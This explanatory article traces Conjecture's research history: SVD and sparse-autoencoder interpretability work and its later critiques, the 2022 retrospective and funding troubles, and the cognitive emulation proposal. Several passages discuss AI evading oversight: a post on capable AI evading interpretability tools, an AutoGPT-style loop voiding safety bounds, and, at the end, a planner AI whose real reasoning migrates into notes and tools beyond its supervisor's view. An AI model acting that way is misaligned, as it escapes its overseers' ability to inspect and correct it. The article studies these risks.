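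To translate directions in the residual stream into words, Millidge and Black used the model's final matrix, the unembedding matrix, which converts the residual stream into a score for each of about 50,000 tokens. They applied it to one singular direction at a time and looked at the highest-scoring tokens. In a late attention head of GPT-2 Medium, the top tokens for one direction related to writing, those for others to recordings or newspapers, and those for another to social media, especially Twitter. Some directions had opposite meanings at their two ends, such as fire and ice.

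They then labelled 960 directions by hand, the first 40 for the MLP in each of the model's 24 blocks, which took about six hours. A direction counted as interpretable if roughly 70 to 80% of its top tokens shared a theme. About 70 to 80% of the leading directions in the later blocks met this standard, but most in the first few blocks did not. Matrices of random numbers produced no themes.

To label more directions, the team had OpenAI's text-davinci-002 propose a theme for each list of words, then used a second prompt to check the proposal. They did this for the first 30 directions of every MLP in three sizes of GPT-2. The share that passed the check rose from about 40 or 50% in early blocks to 80 or 90% in late ones. The labelling model tended to invent themes, and it gave the same confident answer at almost any temperature, which the team attributed to the mode collapse that Janus had described.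 The hand labels and the automatic ones also differed on which directions in a block were clearest.

Because the pieces of the sum are separate, it is easy to subtract one. Removing the "fire" direction from its attention head sharply lowered the probability that the model would complete a suitable prompt with "fire", and removing the "ice" direction raised the probability of "fire". A single deletion rarely changed the model's overall behavior, because the same information passes through many blocks.

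Readers found two weaknesses in the method. If two singular values are nearly equal, a little noise in the matrix mixes their directions, so neither direction has much meaning alone. The method also can't return more directions than the matrix has dimensions (64 for an attention head in GPT-2 Medium), while superposition implies there are many more features than dimensions. One reader suggested sparse coding, which doesn't have this limit.

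The approach has still found some use. The software library TransformerLens has a function that extracts singular directions from the same three kinds of matrix. *Beyond Components* (2025) uses singular directions to separate several computations inside one attention head or MLP. *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* (2026) recommends decomposing MLP weights as an alternative that takes less compute than sparse autoencoders, which were standard by then.

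### Sparse autoencoders

Conjecture was already working on sparse coding. In December 2022 Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Millidge published an interim report, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. If the superposition hypothesis is right, a layer's activations combine a few features from a long list, and the problem is to recover the list from the activations alone.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to reproduce its input through a wide middle layer. Call the activations it receives **x**. The first half computes **c** = ReLU(*E***x** + **b**), a list of strengths, one for each entry in a "dictionary" of candidate features. The second half rebuilds the input as *D***c**, where each column of *D* is one candidate direction of length one. Apart from constant factors, training minimises

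‖**x** − *D***c**‖² + *α*‖**c**‖₁.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second adds up the strengths in **c**, so every feature the autoencoder uses adds to the loss, and it learns to reconstruct each input from only a few features. The coefficient *α* sets the weight of this second term.

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so the team first made artificial data with known features. They drew 512 random directions in a 256-dimensional space and combined about five of them in each of about 15 million samples. To make the data more realistic, they had some features appear more often than others and some pairs tend to appear together. After training, they found the dictionary entry closest in direction to each true feature and averaged the similarities. An average of 1 would mean that the dictionary had recovered the direction of every true feature exactly.

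The autoencoder recovered the features almost completely. The team had not assumed it would, because a dictionary can reconstruct the data well from the wrong directions, as happened when *α* was too low. Recovery worked for values of *α* between about 0.03 and 0.3, and for dictionaries up to eight times longer than the true list of features.

The method was harder to apply to real activations, which the team took from the MLP layers of a 31-million-parameter language model trained on Wikipedia text. Without known features to compare against, they relied on two indirect signs that had worked on the artificial data. A dictionary that is too long should contain dead entries, which never activate, and two dictionaries that are both long enough should agree, because wrong dictionaries can differ in many ways but there is only one right answer. But no dead entries appeared even in the largest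 dictionaries, and dictionaries of different sizes often disagreed.

Taken literally, the lack of dead entries meant that there were more than 100,000 features in 256 dimensions. The report called the evidence for this very weak, but noted that if it were true, extracting a large model's features might take more compute than training the model. It suggested that building models without superposition might be better. Cognitive emulation, which Conjecture announced two months later, rests on a similar preference for systems that are understandable by construction.

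Early in 2023, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge tried a much smaller language model, only 16 numbers wide, and the signs matched those from the artificial data more closely. Their slides, *Minor sparse coding update*, list 31 features from a random sample. Some are clear, such as Greek letters, or the full stop after "Mr" and "Dr". They marked six as polysemantic or possibly so, including one that responded both to equations and to words about the brain. They had not yet compared the features with neurons or random directions, so the slides don't show whether the method had reduced polysemanticity.

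### What others made of the method

Conjecture did not release its code, but the method was simple enough to rebuild from the description. By June 2023 several outsiders had reproduced the result on artificial data, and one group had published its own code. Two larger studies appeared that autumn. Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues, whom Sharkey supervised, made the missing comparison and found that sparse autoencoder features scored as more interpretable on average than neurons. Anthropic's researchers trained autoencoders with dictionaries of up to 131,072 entries on eight billion activation samples from a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. OpenAI later trained autoencoders on activations from GPT-4. The interpretability company Goodfire cited the Conjecture report when it described its tool for steering Meta's Llama 3.

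Conjecture shares the credit for this, since an Anthropic researcher commented under the report that his team had been working on something very similar. In a later review, Sharkey guessed that the report had brought the wider research programme forward by 0.1 to 4 months. Sharkey also regretted publishing the figure of 100,000 features, which many readers had taken too seriously, and suspected that the autoencoders had needed more training.

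The review also describes faults in the method. The penalty on strengths makes the autoencoder underestimate them. For example, if the true strength is 2 and the loss for an estimate *c* is (*c* − 2)² + *c*, the loss is lowest at *c* = 1.5. More seriously, the features the autoencoder separates most easily may not be the ones the model uses in its own computation, and a list of features doesn't show how they interact.

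Later research added to these doubts. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) applied the method to untrained transformers with random weights and found features about as interpretable as those from trained models. This suggests that being able to label a feature is weak evidence that the model learned it.

*Sparse but Wrong* (2025) found that an autoencoder allowed too few active features at once merges features that tend to occur together, because a blend of "royal" and "male", for example, rebuilds more of the input than either could alone. Under such a limit, an autoencoder with the correct features had a worse reconstruction error on artificial data than one with merged features, so the usual way of comparing autoencoders would reject the correct one. The study also found signs of merging in Google's Gemma 2 model. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) expands the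 kind of test Conjecture ran on artificial data with known features into a large benchmark for diagnosing such failures. It also reports that on real models, sparse autoencoders are worse at detecting a given concept than simple classifiers trained to detect it.

In 2026 several researchers questioned whether neurons were really so hard to interpret. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a computation in a language model involves about as few MLP neurons as sparse autoencoder features. In October Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its classic evidence for superposition. He blames the confusing late layers of InceptionV1 mainly on flaws in its architecture, and reports that after ordinary improvements 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer are easy to interpret. Conjecture's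 neuron for dog noses and metal poles came from one of those late layers.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, supported this with an experiment on a Qwen model. When they kept only the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons in the parts they tested, prediction loss rose by 2.9%. In reply, inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured 23 open models and found that larger ones need more neurons for each token, though a smaller share of their total. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many as the smallest, so a complete explanation of what a model does gets longer as models grow.

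Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, help reconcile the old finding with the new one by examining what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. A neuron may fire on many unrelated inputs, but it contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. Their companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that neurons steer a model about as well as trained methods do, but usually detect harmful text less well than trained classifiers.

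Sparse autoencoders remain in use, though researchers now have other methods too. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) calls them a valuable tool and introduces a new variant. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that also reconstructs activations through a bottleneck, but the bottleneck is a description in English. Anthropic used this method when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release.

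### Where the staff went

All three people behind the sparse autoencoder report had left Conjecture by June 2023. Millidge helped found Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests AI systems for deception and other dangerous behaviour, then co-founded the AI company Zyphra. Sharkey continued interpretability research at Apollo and was still there when *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) was published. Contributors to this survey also came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities.

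Conjecture dropped its interpretability research almost as quickly as its simulator work. "Simulators" gave readers a way to talk about language models, but experiments that might have tested it were slow to come. The sparse autoencoder report, by contrast, described a procedure that people outside the company could run, check against known answers and correct. Most of what they learned from it came after Conjecture had stopped.

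## Why did Conjecture turn away from simulators?

On 23 November 2022, less than three months after "Simulators" appeared, Conjecture's leaders published *Conjecture: a retrospective after 8 months of work*. Leahy, Black and colleagues (2022) concluded that most of the company's efforts had made no meaningful progress on alignment. Their judgment covered the simulator work, the interpretability research and nearly everything else the company had tried.

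### The standard and the verdicts

Leahy and colleagues judged interpretability research by its "new affordances", meaning concrete things that the research lets people do for the first time. A better description of how language models work would meet this standard only if it led to something like a tool that reliably caught a model lying.

Leahy's expectations about AI progress help explain why eight months seemed long enough to judge. He told an interviewer in 2022 that Conjecture took seriously the possibility of AGI within five years, and that even a 30% chance was reason enough to act accordingly. Eight months was more than an eighth of that time. For the same reason, Conjecture's leaders didn't think it mattered whether they had done well for a new organisation.

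The simulator work did badly by this standard. Leahy and colleagues acknowledged that the essay was popular and hoped it had sharpened people's intuitions, but they wrote that experienced alignment researchers, who already had deep intuitions about GPT-like models, "didn't find the framing helpful". They also regretted that the company had spent months on one main output, when short projects might have produced new evidence or settled a disagreement between researchers. They had more hope for Janus's post on mode collapse, published that month, which reported behaviour in particular models that other people could check.

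They did not say which experienced researchers they meant, or how many. Later comments mostly support the claim but disagree about how much it matters. On the LessWrong page *All of janus's Comments + Replies*, Janus wrote that the essay "mostly says obvious and uncontroversial things", and that it contributed by pointing them out to people who hadn't noticed and giving them words for them. In June 2023, anonymous critics assessing Conjecture also thought that most researchers working on language model alignment already had similar ideas, and that the essay mainly helped newcomers. One safety researcher replied that writing down what a handful of experts know is still a contribution, and that most of those experts had not thought through the details as carefully as Janus. A reader who knew the founders from EleutherAI was harsher, dating the core idea to mid-2021 at the latest and complaining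 that another year of work had not made it technically precise.

The essay probably taught many people something, but Conjecture's leaders wanted to solve alignment within a few years, and they had seen no sign that the simulator framing was helping them do it.

The other research was not much more successful. The polytope work gave no clear guidance on how to interpret a network, and the team had spent too long polishing it. A post on how a capable AI might evade interpretability tools raised a conceptual problem but offered no technical answer. The epistemology team under Adam Shimi had explained why alignment is hard and why it needs many approaches, but had "mostly pointed at the hard problem rather than cut it". The company was pleased with the software it had built to run large models and with its administrative support for two training programmes, ARENA and the London cohort of SERI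 MATS, but its leaders counted neither as direct progress on alignment.

### Refine

Refine, Shimi's incubator, was easier to judge because it had a specific target. Shimi wanted each participant to end up with a radically different research agenda. The Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable grantmaker, paid five people to take part between August and October 2022. They spent two weeks on the history and philosophy of science and the nature of the alignment problem, then ten weeks developing ideas and writing them up. Shimi mentored them and gave feedback, but did not steer them towards a research programme of his own.

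In Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022), Shimi scored the programme 0 out of 5. Two of the five participants were pursuing their own projects, but these were not radically different from established approaches. A third was still building an agenda, a fourth had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and the fifth needed to learn more before working on alignment directly. Together they had written about 25 posts, and all five said they would highly recommend the programme.

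Shimi thought recruitment was part of the problem. Conjecture had advertised on websites and chat servers used by rationalists (the community around LessWrong) and effective altruists (who try to direct money and careers to where they do the most good). As a result, most applicants had similar backgrounds, and the programme was unlikely to attract a linguist or a sociologist. Shimi also wished that participants had spent their first weeks surveying existing research and looking for holes in it.

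Shimi also doubted the programme's aim of training new researchers, because it left them to work out what would solve alignment, which Shimi thought was the question that mattered. Conjecture planned no second cohort, and Shimi went back to the epistemology team. Leahy objected to "Simulators" for a similar reason, because it offered a new way of thinking about language models but left the solution to someone else.

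### Faster research

Leahy and colleagues responded by replacing long investigations with short cycles and promising to publish more often, even if some results turned out to be stupid. They said the faster pace was already working, as the interpretability team had learned more in the previous two months than in the first six.

Alex Flint, an alignment researcher, questioned this in a reply, saying that progress on alignment had usually come from people who stared at the problem for a long time, and asking how Conjecture chose a topic for a two-week sprint. "Simulators" supports Flint's point, since it grew out of Janus's months with GPT-3. The sparse autoencoder report supports Conjecture's approach, because it appeared only three weeks after the retrospective and had a large influence. Lee Sharkey, its lead author, later thought this partly vindicated the policy of publishing quick, scrappy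 results. The short cycles probably suited interpretability better than the kind of thinking that had produced "Simulators", because a small interpretability experiment can settle a question.

### Money

Leahy explained Conjecture's original plan for many small teams to the same interviewer by saying, "If you need to roll high, roll many dice." Under that plan, the company could have kept funding the simulator research even if its leaders thought it would probably fail. But Leahy also said that Conjecture had people it wanted to hire, and projects and managers for them, and lacked only the money.

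In November, Leahy and colleagues still thought that a larger portfolio of bets gave the best chance of success, but they could not afford one, so they decided to concentrate on a single agenda. This is the clearest financial reason they gave for narrowing the research, and it meant that each line of work now had to compete with the others.

Some of the shortage came from the founders' own choices. They had chosen venture capital over charitable grants in April, but then spent much of the year courting charitable funders. Conjecture's staff spent a month in the San Francisco Bay Area, where many of the funders lived, and up to eleven of them a day worked from an office shared by AI safety researchers. In August the company discussed its plans with staff of the FTX Future Fund, the charitable fund of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, and with about fifteen people who helped the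 fund choose its grants.

All this took far longer than Leahy and colleagues had expected and used up time that senior staff could have spent on research. They thought it was worse that, for a few months, they had shaped the research to make it legible to funders, which slowed it down. They had also overpolished their work for fear of embarrassing themselves.

The anonymous critics, by contrast, found many of the company's posts hard to understand and evaluate, and wanted clearer assumptions and more evidence. The two complaints are compatible, because months of polishing can improve an essay's prose without adding a test of its claims. "Simulators" is long and carefully argued, but it reports no original experiments.

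FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, twelve days before the retrospective. Bankman-Fried was an early investor in Conjecture, and the Future Fund had been one of the largest new sources of money for AI safety. Leahy and colleagues referred only to "recent events", without naming FTX. They wrote that alignment funding was scarce even without those events, and that existing funders could not support ambitious plans to expand the research. They did not say whether the collapse had cost Conjecture any grant or investment money. According to the June 2023 critics, Conjecture had tried to raise a large round from investors close to effective altruism, and turned towards ordinary venture capital when that largely failed.

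By November the founders wished they had built products sooner and spent more of their fundraising effort on venture capitalists. They had a new product team making demonstrations, and they were setting up a separate brand, Lemma Labs, to sell the results. They planned to make several products quickly, test them with outside users and keep the ones people liked. The company promised this would not take resources from research, and repeated that it would not build models beyond the state of the art.

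The simulator framing had little commercial value for a company looking for customers, because a business that wants the same task done properly every time has no use for the unpredictability that Janus valued in base models. Leahy later made this part of the case for cognitive emulation, writing in *Conjecture: 2 Years* (2024) that companies wanted AI that reliably carried out instructions, not "a quirky brain in a jar with a personality disorder". By then Conjecture was working with its first business customers, so the remark is better evidence of how the company sold its new direction than of why it chose that direction in 2022.

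### Replies from Ben Pace and Neel Nanda

Ben Pace, who worked on LessWrong, welcomed the retrospective. He had urged Conjecture's founders to publish their ideas so that outsiders could evaluate them, and was glad they had. He called Janus's posts and the infohazard policy thoughtful, though he disagreed with parts of both. He judged the company's competence and focus on alignment to be much better than he had expected, at about the 88th percentile of the outcomes he had imagined.

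Pace worried about the products, writing that publishing them "sounds potentially like the beginning of the end". He thought Conjecture might need three to five years of focused effort to become clearly profitable, and that alignment would suffer in the meantime. A successful product would also show competitors how much money AI could make. Pace thought the ethical option might be a small market that Conjecture could have to itself, earning only what it needed. He admitted he was not sure what he would do in the founders' place if the wealthy charitable funders wouldn't pay.

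Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, also thought that none of Conjecture's work had addressed the core difficulties of alignment. He thought some of its mistakes would be easy to fix and others much harder. He strongly supported its decision to publish quickly, because many small interpretability findings took only a day's work and went unpublished. Academics have a reason to hold such findings back, since they can lose credit if someone else publishes first. Most of Conjecture's staff weren't seeking academic careers, so they had less to lose by sharing partial results.

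Pace and Nanda disagreed about how Conjecture should deal with other AI companies. Pace felt that Conjecture was so intent on keeping everyone friendly that it would not criticise people who might be endangering civilisation. Nanda answered that bluntness can end cooperation before it starts, and gave the example of Leah Garcés, who works with chicken farmers to reduce factory farming. He thought a person could hold firm beliefs without announcing all of them. Neither questioned the retrospective's conclusions about "Simulators".

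### Dating the shift

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2022 | Conjecture launches, with new ways of thinking about language models as its first research direction |
| Late summer 2022 | The first ideas behind cognitive emulation take shape, according to Leahy |
| September 2022 | Janus publishes "Simulators" |
| 11 November 2022 | FTX files for bankruptcy |
| 23 November 2022 | Conjecture publishes its retrospective |
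| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 25 February 2023 | Conjecture announces cognitive emulation |

ChatGPT cannot have caused the negative verdict in Conjecture's retrospective, because OpenAI released it a week later. ChatGPT did make the trained assistant, rather than the base model, the kind of AI that most people knew. But Conjecture already knew that post-training changes how a model behaves, since Janus had described this in an earlier OpenAI model at the start of November.

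ChatGPT may still have influenced Conjecture's choice of a replacement for simulator research. In November, Leahy and colleagues had criticized the simulator work but not ruled out more of it, since they were drafting an agenda that would combine interpretability, epistemology, research tools and the study of language models. Three months later, Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation* (2023) announced a new main proposal, to build systems whose limits people can predict. The company chose this replacement, or at least announced it, after millions of people had started using ChatGPT. Leahy wrote that the ideas became clearer in late 2022 and early 2023, but did not give ChatGPT as a reason.

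The FTX collapse came only twelve days before the retrospective, but it could still have affected it. It can't explain the months the company had lost to fundraising or its disappointment with research it had already finished. It may have made the founders more anxious to narrow the agenda and find customers.

If Leahy remembered correctly, Conjecture's leaders were already considering another approach when "Simulators" came out in late summer 2022, and by November they were judging the essay with a possible successor in mind. However, he wrote this about eighteen months later, in an article presenting cognitive emulation to potential customers, and people often recognise the beginnings of an idea only in hindsight. The June 2023 critics believed that the leadership was still excited about "Simulators" in the third quarter of 2022. Both accounts could be true, since the founders could be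 proud of the essay while doubting that the company should do more work like it.

Conjecture's founders chose cognitive emulation over interpretability because they preferred systems that are understandable by construction. Their shortage of money explains why they wanted one agenda, but not why they chose this one. The shortage of results does not fully explain the choice either. The sparse autoencoder report gave outsiders something new to do, as the retrospective had asked, and Conjecture gave up that work as well.

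### When the authors left

Janus was at Conjecture when "Simulators" appeared. The blog Astral Codex Ten first mentioned Janus on 19 September 2022 and described the author as working at the company, according to *Janus*, an entry in an index of the blog. The retrospective included the November post on mode collapse in Conjecture's research. The June 2023 critics described Janus as two people sharing a pseudonym and wrote that both had left in late 2022. They therefore left within a few weeks of the negative verdict, probably after it.

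By February 2023 Janus was writing from outside Conjecture. *Cyborgism* thanked "various people at Conjecture" for helping to develop its ideas, and singled out Leahy and Daniel Clothiaux. *Janus*, a half-joking profile on gwern.net, lists Janus as a 2023 SERI MATS mentor and a founder of Conjecture, though the company's own announcement contradicts the founder claim. None of these documents gives the date when Nicholas Kees, the co-author of *Searching for Search* and *Cyborgism*, left.

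The public record does not show why Janus left. The founders' disappointment with the simulator work and a wish to work independently are both plausible reasons. The little indirect evidence there is gives no sign of a public quarrel. Leahy supplied the name for cyborgism, and in June 2023 Janus attacked the anonymous critique of Conjecture, calling its evidence cherry-picked and its treatment of Leahy's character one-sided. Janus was also defending "Simulators" in that reply, so it is only weak evidence about relations with the company.

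According to the same critics, many of the interpretability researchers, including Sharkey, left after Conjecture had turned to cognitive emulation. Janus left before the company announced it, so the person best able to argue for the simulator framing was no longer there when Conjecture presented the replacement. Other staff still took some interest in the questions Janus had raised, as in the mode collapse tests of March 2023.

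## What is cognitive emulation, and why was it meant to be safer?

Cognitive emulation, or CoEm, is a plan to build AI from parts that follow the steps a person would take, so that developers can state the limits of the whole system before they run it. In its February 2023 proposal, Conjecture aimed for "predictably boundable systems, not directly aligned AGIs". Developers of a bounded system know only what it can and cannot do, so people could not leave it to act alone as they could an aligned AGI, and it will do harm if a malicious or careless user directs it to. Conjecture thought such a system would be far easier to build than an aligned AGI, and hoped to use it for the remaining alignment research.

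The proposal contains almost no engineering detail. The company wrote that it would share little because other developers were racing to build the most powerful and general AI they could. It claimed no credit for the ideas and named several people and groups with similar ones, including Chris Olah, Paul Christiano and Ought, a nonprofit that built research tools out of small language-model steps.

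### Magic

Conjecture wanted to avoid what it called "Magic", meaning any computation that works without anyone knowing how. By this definition, most modern machine learning is Magic, and so is much of human intuition. Developers usually give a system new abilities by adding more Magic. They train a larger network with more computing power and find out afterwards what it has learned. They can predict fairly well how far the prediction error will fall as a network grows, but not which abilities it will gain. People were still discovering abilities in GPT-3 long after its release. Conjecture feared that a developer working this way could go from a harmless system to a dangerous one without noticing.

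Conjecture expected that some Magic would remain, but it wanted to use as little as possible and keep track of each place where it did. It followed the example of Rust, a programming language that prevents unsafe uses of memory by default. A programmer who needs one has to mark that piece of code with the keyword "unsafe", which shows others where to look first if a memory fault appears later. The developers of a cognitive emulation would likewise mark the steps whose workings nobody understands.

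Conjecture wanted a system that people could trust because they understood how it worked. Each step could run on a neural network or on ordinary code, as long as it produced what human reasoning would produce, without unexplained side effects in the background, which Conjecture called leaks. This differs from copying a brain, which the word "emulation" may suggest and which the economist Robin Hanson had written about under the name "em". People who consider ems a safe route to AGI trust the copying process, since a faithful copy of a trustworthy person should act as that person would, even though the copy is as opaque as the original.

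### Why human-like steps should set a limit

Conjecture wanted to imitate people because their abilities and limits are familiar. It didn't think human minds were especially safe, and it expected them to go wrong if they improved themselves for long enough. But societies have a great deal of experience with what people can and can't do, and laws and institutions rely on those limits. If an AI stays within them, its failures should be of kinds that people recognise. Under the proposal's test for this, it should be possible to replace the people in any arrangement with cognitive emulations without breaking the arrangement or changing it drastically. The proposal treats a system that fails this test as only a slightly fancier unaligned AGI.

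People can also work hard at almost any goal, as speedrunners do to finish a video game a little faster. Conjecture expected to keep this flexibility while leaving out emotions, values and desires. It thought these were mostly separable from reasoning, but offered no evidence for this.

Leahy explained the idea more fully in June 2023 on Spencer Greenberg's podcast Clearer Thinking, in the episode *Will AI destroy civilization in the near future?* Someone who can't read code and asks GPT-4 for a program can't tell whether it does what they wanted, or whether it also does something else. GPT-4 will explain the code if asked, but it may give a completely different explanation the next time, because it has no access to the process that produced its answer. A cognitive emulation would return the program with a trace, a record of the evidence and reasoning behind each decision, and the user could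 open any entry to see what it is based on. The trace is useful only if its entries are what actually caused the result, which may not be true of an explanation written afterwards.

Leahy cited his own computer as evidence that such a trace is possible. He didn't know how all of it worked, but thousands of engineers had to explain its parts to one another to build it, so for every part some person can follow the chain of reasoning. He inferred that all of science is done in steps simple enough to communicate. People can hold only about seven items in mind at once, so they put the rest into language, diagrams, tools and institutions. An AI that copied this public process would not need the leaps of logic that a neural network might learn and that no human could follow. Leahy said he was not certain it would work.

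### The 2024 recipe

A year after the proposal, Conjecture was willing to outline how such a system is built. According to Leahy's *Conjecture: 2 Years*, the developers first break a cognitive task into primitive operations. They then get a language model, combined with ordinary software, to perform each operation reliably. They do this with fine-tuning (further training on examples of one operation), synthetic data (examples generated by a program or another model), and scaffolding (code that feeds the model its input and handles its output). Finally, they combine the operations into larger tasks while keeping each operation separate.

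Suppose a company wants to know which of three suppliers charged the least per item last year. A chatbot would read all the invoices and give an answer. In a cognitive emulation, a small language model would only find the price and quantity on each invoice, and ordinary code would convert the currencies, add up the totals, divide and compare. The only Magic is in reading the invoices, and a clerk can check any reading against the invoice itself. The developers could also train the model on thousands of artificial invoices for which they already know the right figures.

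Leahy claimed that cognitive emulation systems could perform their building blocks with perfect accuracy, and that a system able to do a task once could do it any number of times. He conceded that GPT-4 might write better poetry.

Reliability matters so much because errors accumulate. If one failure ruins the result, a process of *n* independent steps, each with accuracy *p*, succeeds with probability *pⁿ*. Conjecture applied the same formula to secrets in its infohazard policy.

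| Accuracy of each step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A chain of 100 components that are each right 99% of the time fails almost two times in three. If each is right 99.9% of the time, the chain succeeds 90% of the time. Ordinary software can provide some of this improvement by checking each step and repeating it when the check finds an error. If a step goes wrong 1% of the time and the check catches nine in ten of those errors, about 0.1% of the results are still wrong. This works only if repeating the step gives a fresh chance of success, and a model that reads a smudged 7 as a 1 will probably do so again.

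Perfect accuracy is hard to demonstrate, and Leahy gave no error rates. To be 95% confident that a step fails less than once in 10,000 tries, a developer needs about 30,000 correct results in a row on inputs like those the step will receive in use. Synthetic data make that many tests practical, but the tests are only as realistic as the program that generates them.

The 2024 account also has a different emphasis from the 2023 proposal, which was mostly about knowing a system's limits. The recipe is a plausible way to make a system do exactly what it is told. It is less clear how the recipe would reveal the system's limits, since a system whose every step is dependable could still have abilities that nobody predicted.

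### The same models, used differently

Cognitive emulation and the simulator framing both depend on models trained on human text. Leahy told Greenberg that reproducing human intuition cleanly would take perhaps 50 years of research, but that large language models already captured most of what his design needed from it. The kind of model Janus had studied therefore remained, as the Magic inside some of the components. Janus wanted to see everything such a model could produce and learn how to elicit it, whereas Conjecture now wanted to allow only chosen abilities, such as finding a price on an invoice.

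Both approaches start from the observation that a test with one prompt may miss much of what a network can do, as Janus had argued. From this, Conjecture's leaders concluded that nobody should rely on a system if people keep discovering new abilities in it after its release.

Janus's hope for safety from a predictor without goals depended on the network's internal workings, which nobody could check. A cognitive emulation relies less on them, because the network receives a narrow input and returns a narrow output to human-written code. Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (2023) describes a design that avoids ever larger models, autonomous agents, big black boxes, and training a whole system end to end on its results. Instead, Conjecture would build libraries of small programs for human-level tasks, use language models sparingly, and keep a person in the loop. Users could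 read and edit the steps. Conjecture thought this would replace the risk that an AI pursues the wrong goals with the risk that a person does.

Cognitive emulation resembles cyborgism in that the machine contributes thinking toward a purpose set by a person. Leahy described an emulation as a human reasoner without a personality, which its user would control like an extension of the brain. But Kees and Janus had welcomed a base model's tendency to wander, which the developers of an emulation would treat as a fault.

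### Opaque parts

Many readers who commented under Conjecture's proposal liked the goal but couldn't find a method for reaching it. One called the proposal a set of desiderata that was "missing a 'how'". Another thought it sounded like a wish, and added that if anyone knew how to build human-like systems without Magic, not much of the alignment problem would be left.

A chess player rated about 1400 made a sharper objection to Conjecture's stated aim of building systems "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". The player reported looking only a few moves ahead, no deeper than as a beginner. Puzzles and games had instead improved the player's sense of which moves and positions were good, but this sense was opaque and mostly impossible to put into words. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess with a neural network, seemed to play the same way. If so, an emulation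 of a good chess player would rely on a large piece of Magic.

Greenberg made a similar point to Leahy about scientists, who often follow a hunch they can't justify and reason step by step only when they defend the result to others. Leahy largely agreed and said that neural networks would supply the hunches. He also argued that people overrate hunches, since most science and engineering happens on paper and between people.

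How much this helps depends on the task. When a hunch is hard to find but easy to check, as with a mathematical proof, not knowing where it came from does little harm. When a judgement can only be checked by asking another good judge, the trace would record that the model preferred one option without explaining why. Conjecture's examples, such as writing code to a specification, are mostly of the first kind.

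Another commenter objected that building a system from many components doesn't make it understandable, and that having it output its plans doesn't make it interpretable. Developers would have to demonstrate these properties for a particular architecture. Conjecture had not published an architecture, so neither side could test the claim.

### What counts as the human range

Some readers doubted that "human level" marks a fixed limit. One pointed out that people were bad at arithmetic until they had positional notation, where a digit's place sets its value, and then became surprisingly good. Nobody knows what other mental tricks human brains could learn, and a trick can look like Magic to someone who hasn't learned it.

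Speed is a more immediate difficulty. *A couple of questions about Conjecture's Cognitive Emulation*, a post from April 2023, asks whether a system that writes in seconds what takes a person hours is still within human capability. It gives the example of authoritarian governments, which survive partly because protests start small and grow slowly enough for the police to break them up. This would no longer hold if emulations coordinated much faster than people, and other institutions may depend on human slowness in unnoticed ways. The post adds that any AGI would reshape society, though emulations might do so more mildly.

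This objection seems right about Conjecture's own test. Replacing a hundred slow clerks with a hundred instant ones can change an organisation drastically even if every clerk reasons as before. Leahy partly conceded the point when Greenberg noted that even old chess programs outplay everyone and asked how a machine could be no smarter than a person. Leahy withdrew the phrase and said that an emulation would solve problems the way people do, but might still be superhuman because it never sleeps. This would limit its methods, but not necessarily how much it could achieve with them.

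### Do the limits survive composition?

Leahy described how a user could break the limits. In 2023 hobbyists were running AutoGPT, a program that asks GPT-4 for a plan, carries out the first step, such as a web search, then feeds the result back to GPT-4 and asks what to do next. Leahy expected that if someone put such a loop around a cognitive emulation and told it to build nanotechnology, all guarantees would be gone and people would die. "This does not give you alignment," he said of the design. He imagined users working from a 200-page safety manual and guarding the system as closely as state secrets.

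The bound therefore applies to a system used in a particular way. Three readers had already asked about this in March 2023, in *Questions about Conjecure’s CoEm proposal*. If scientists fully understood a two-year-old's brain, they could say what the child can do now, but not necessarily what the same brain will do at thirty. One of the three, Charlotte, argued that predicting an AI's abilities mostly means predicting whether it can do a task in reasonable time with few enough errors. She thought forecasting how the error rate falls with learning would be about as hard for an understandable system as for any other.

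Calculating how errors accumulate over long tasks supports her argument. At 99% accuracy per step, a system can complete chains of about 69 steps before its chance of success drops below half. At 99.9% the figure is about 690, and at 99.99% about 6,900. Each tenfold reduction in an emulation's error rate therefore also makes it capable of tasks about ten times as long. Developers can calculate this for a known chain of steps, which is an advantage over a black box, but they can't easily list everything that someone might build from 6,900 dependable steps.

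On 11 December 2022, eleven weeks before Conjecture announced the design, Alfour argued to Christiano, who worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), that composition was dangerous. They debated for about two hours on Slack. The summary and transcript appeared as *Christiano (ARC) and GA (Conjecture) Discuss Alignment Cruxes*, where "GA" is Alfour.

Christiano outlined a way to supervise an AI that makes plans. People score its plans with the help of a second AI, which answers questions about what each plan would do. The two AIs share one network and receive the same data, so whatever the planner learns about the world should also be available to the second AI. If the scoring is good enough, a plan to disempower humanity gets a low score, and training favours a planner that proposes good plans.

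The planner would take notes, use tools and store information outside itself. Alfour worried that over time the real thinking might happen in the combination of the planner and these aids, where neither the supervisor nor a researcher examining the network would see it. He compared this with human history. He thought that once people had language, writing and markets, they pursued things further and further from what evolution had selected them for.

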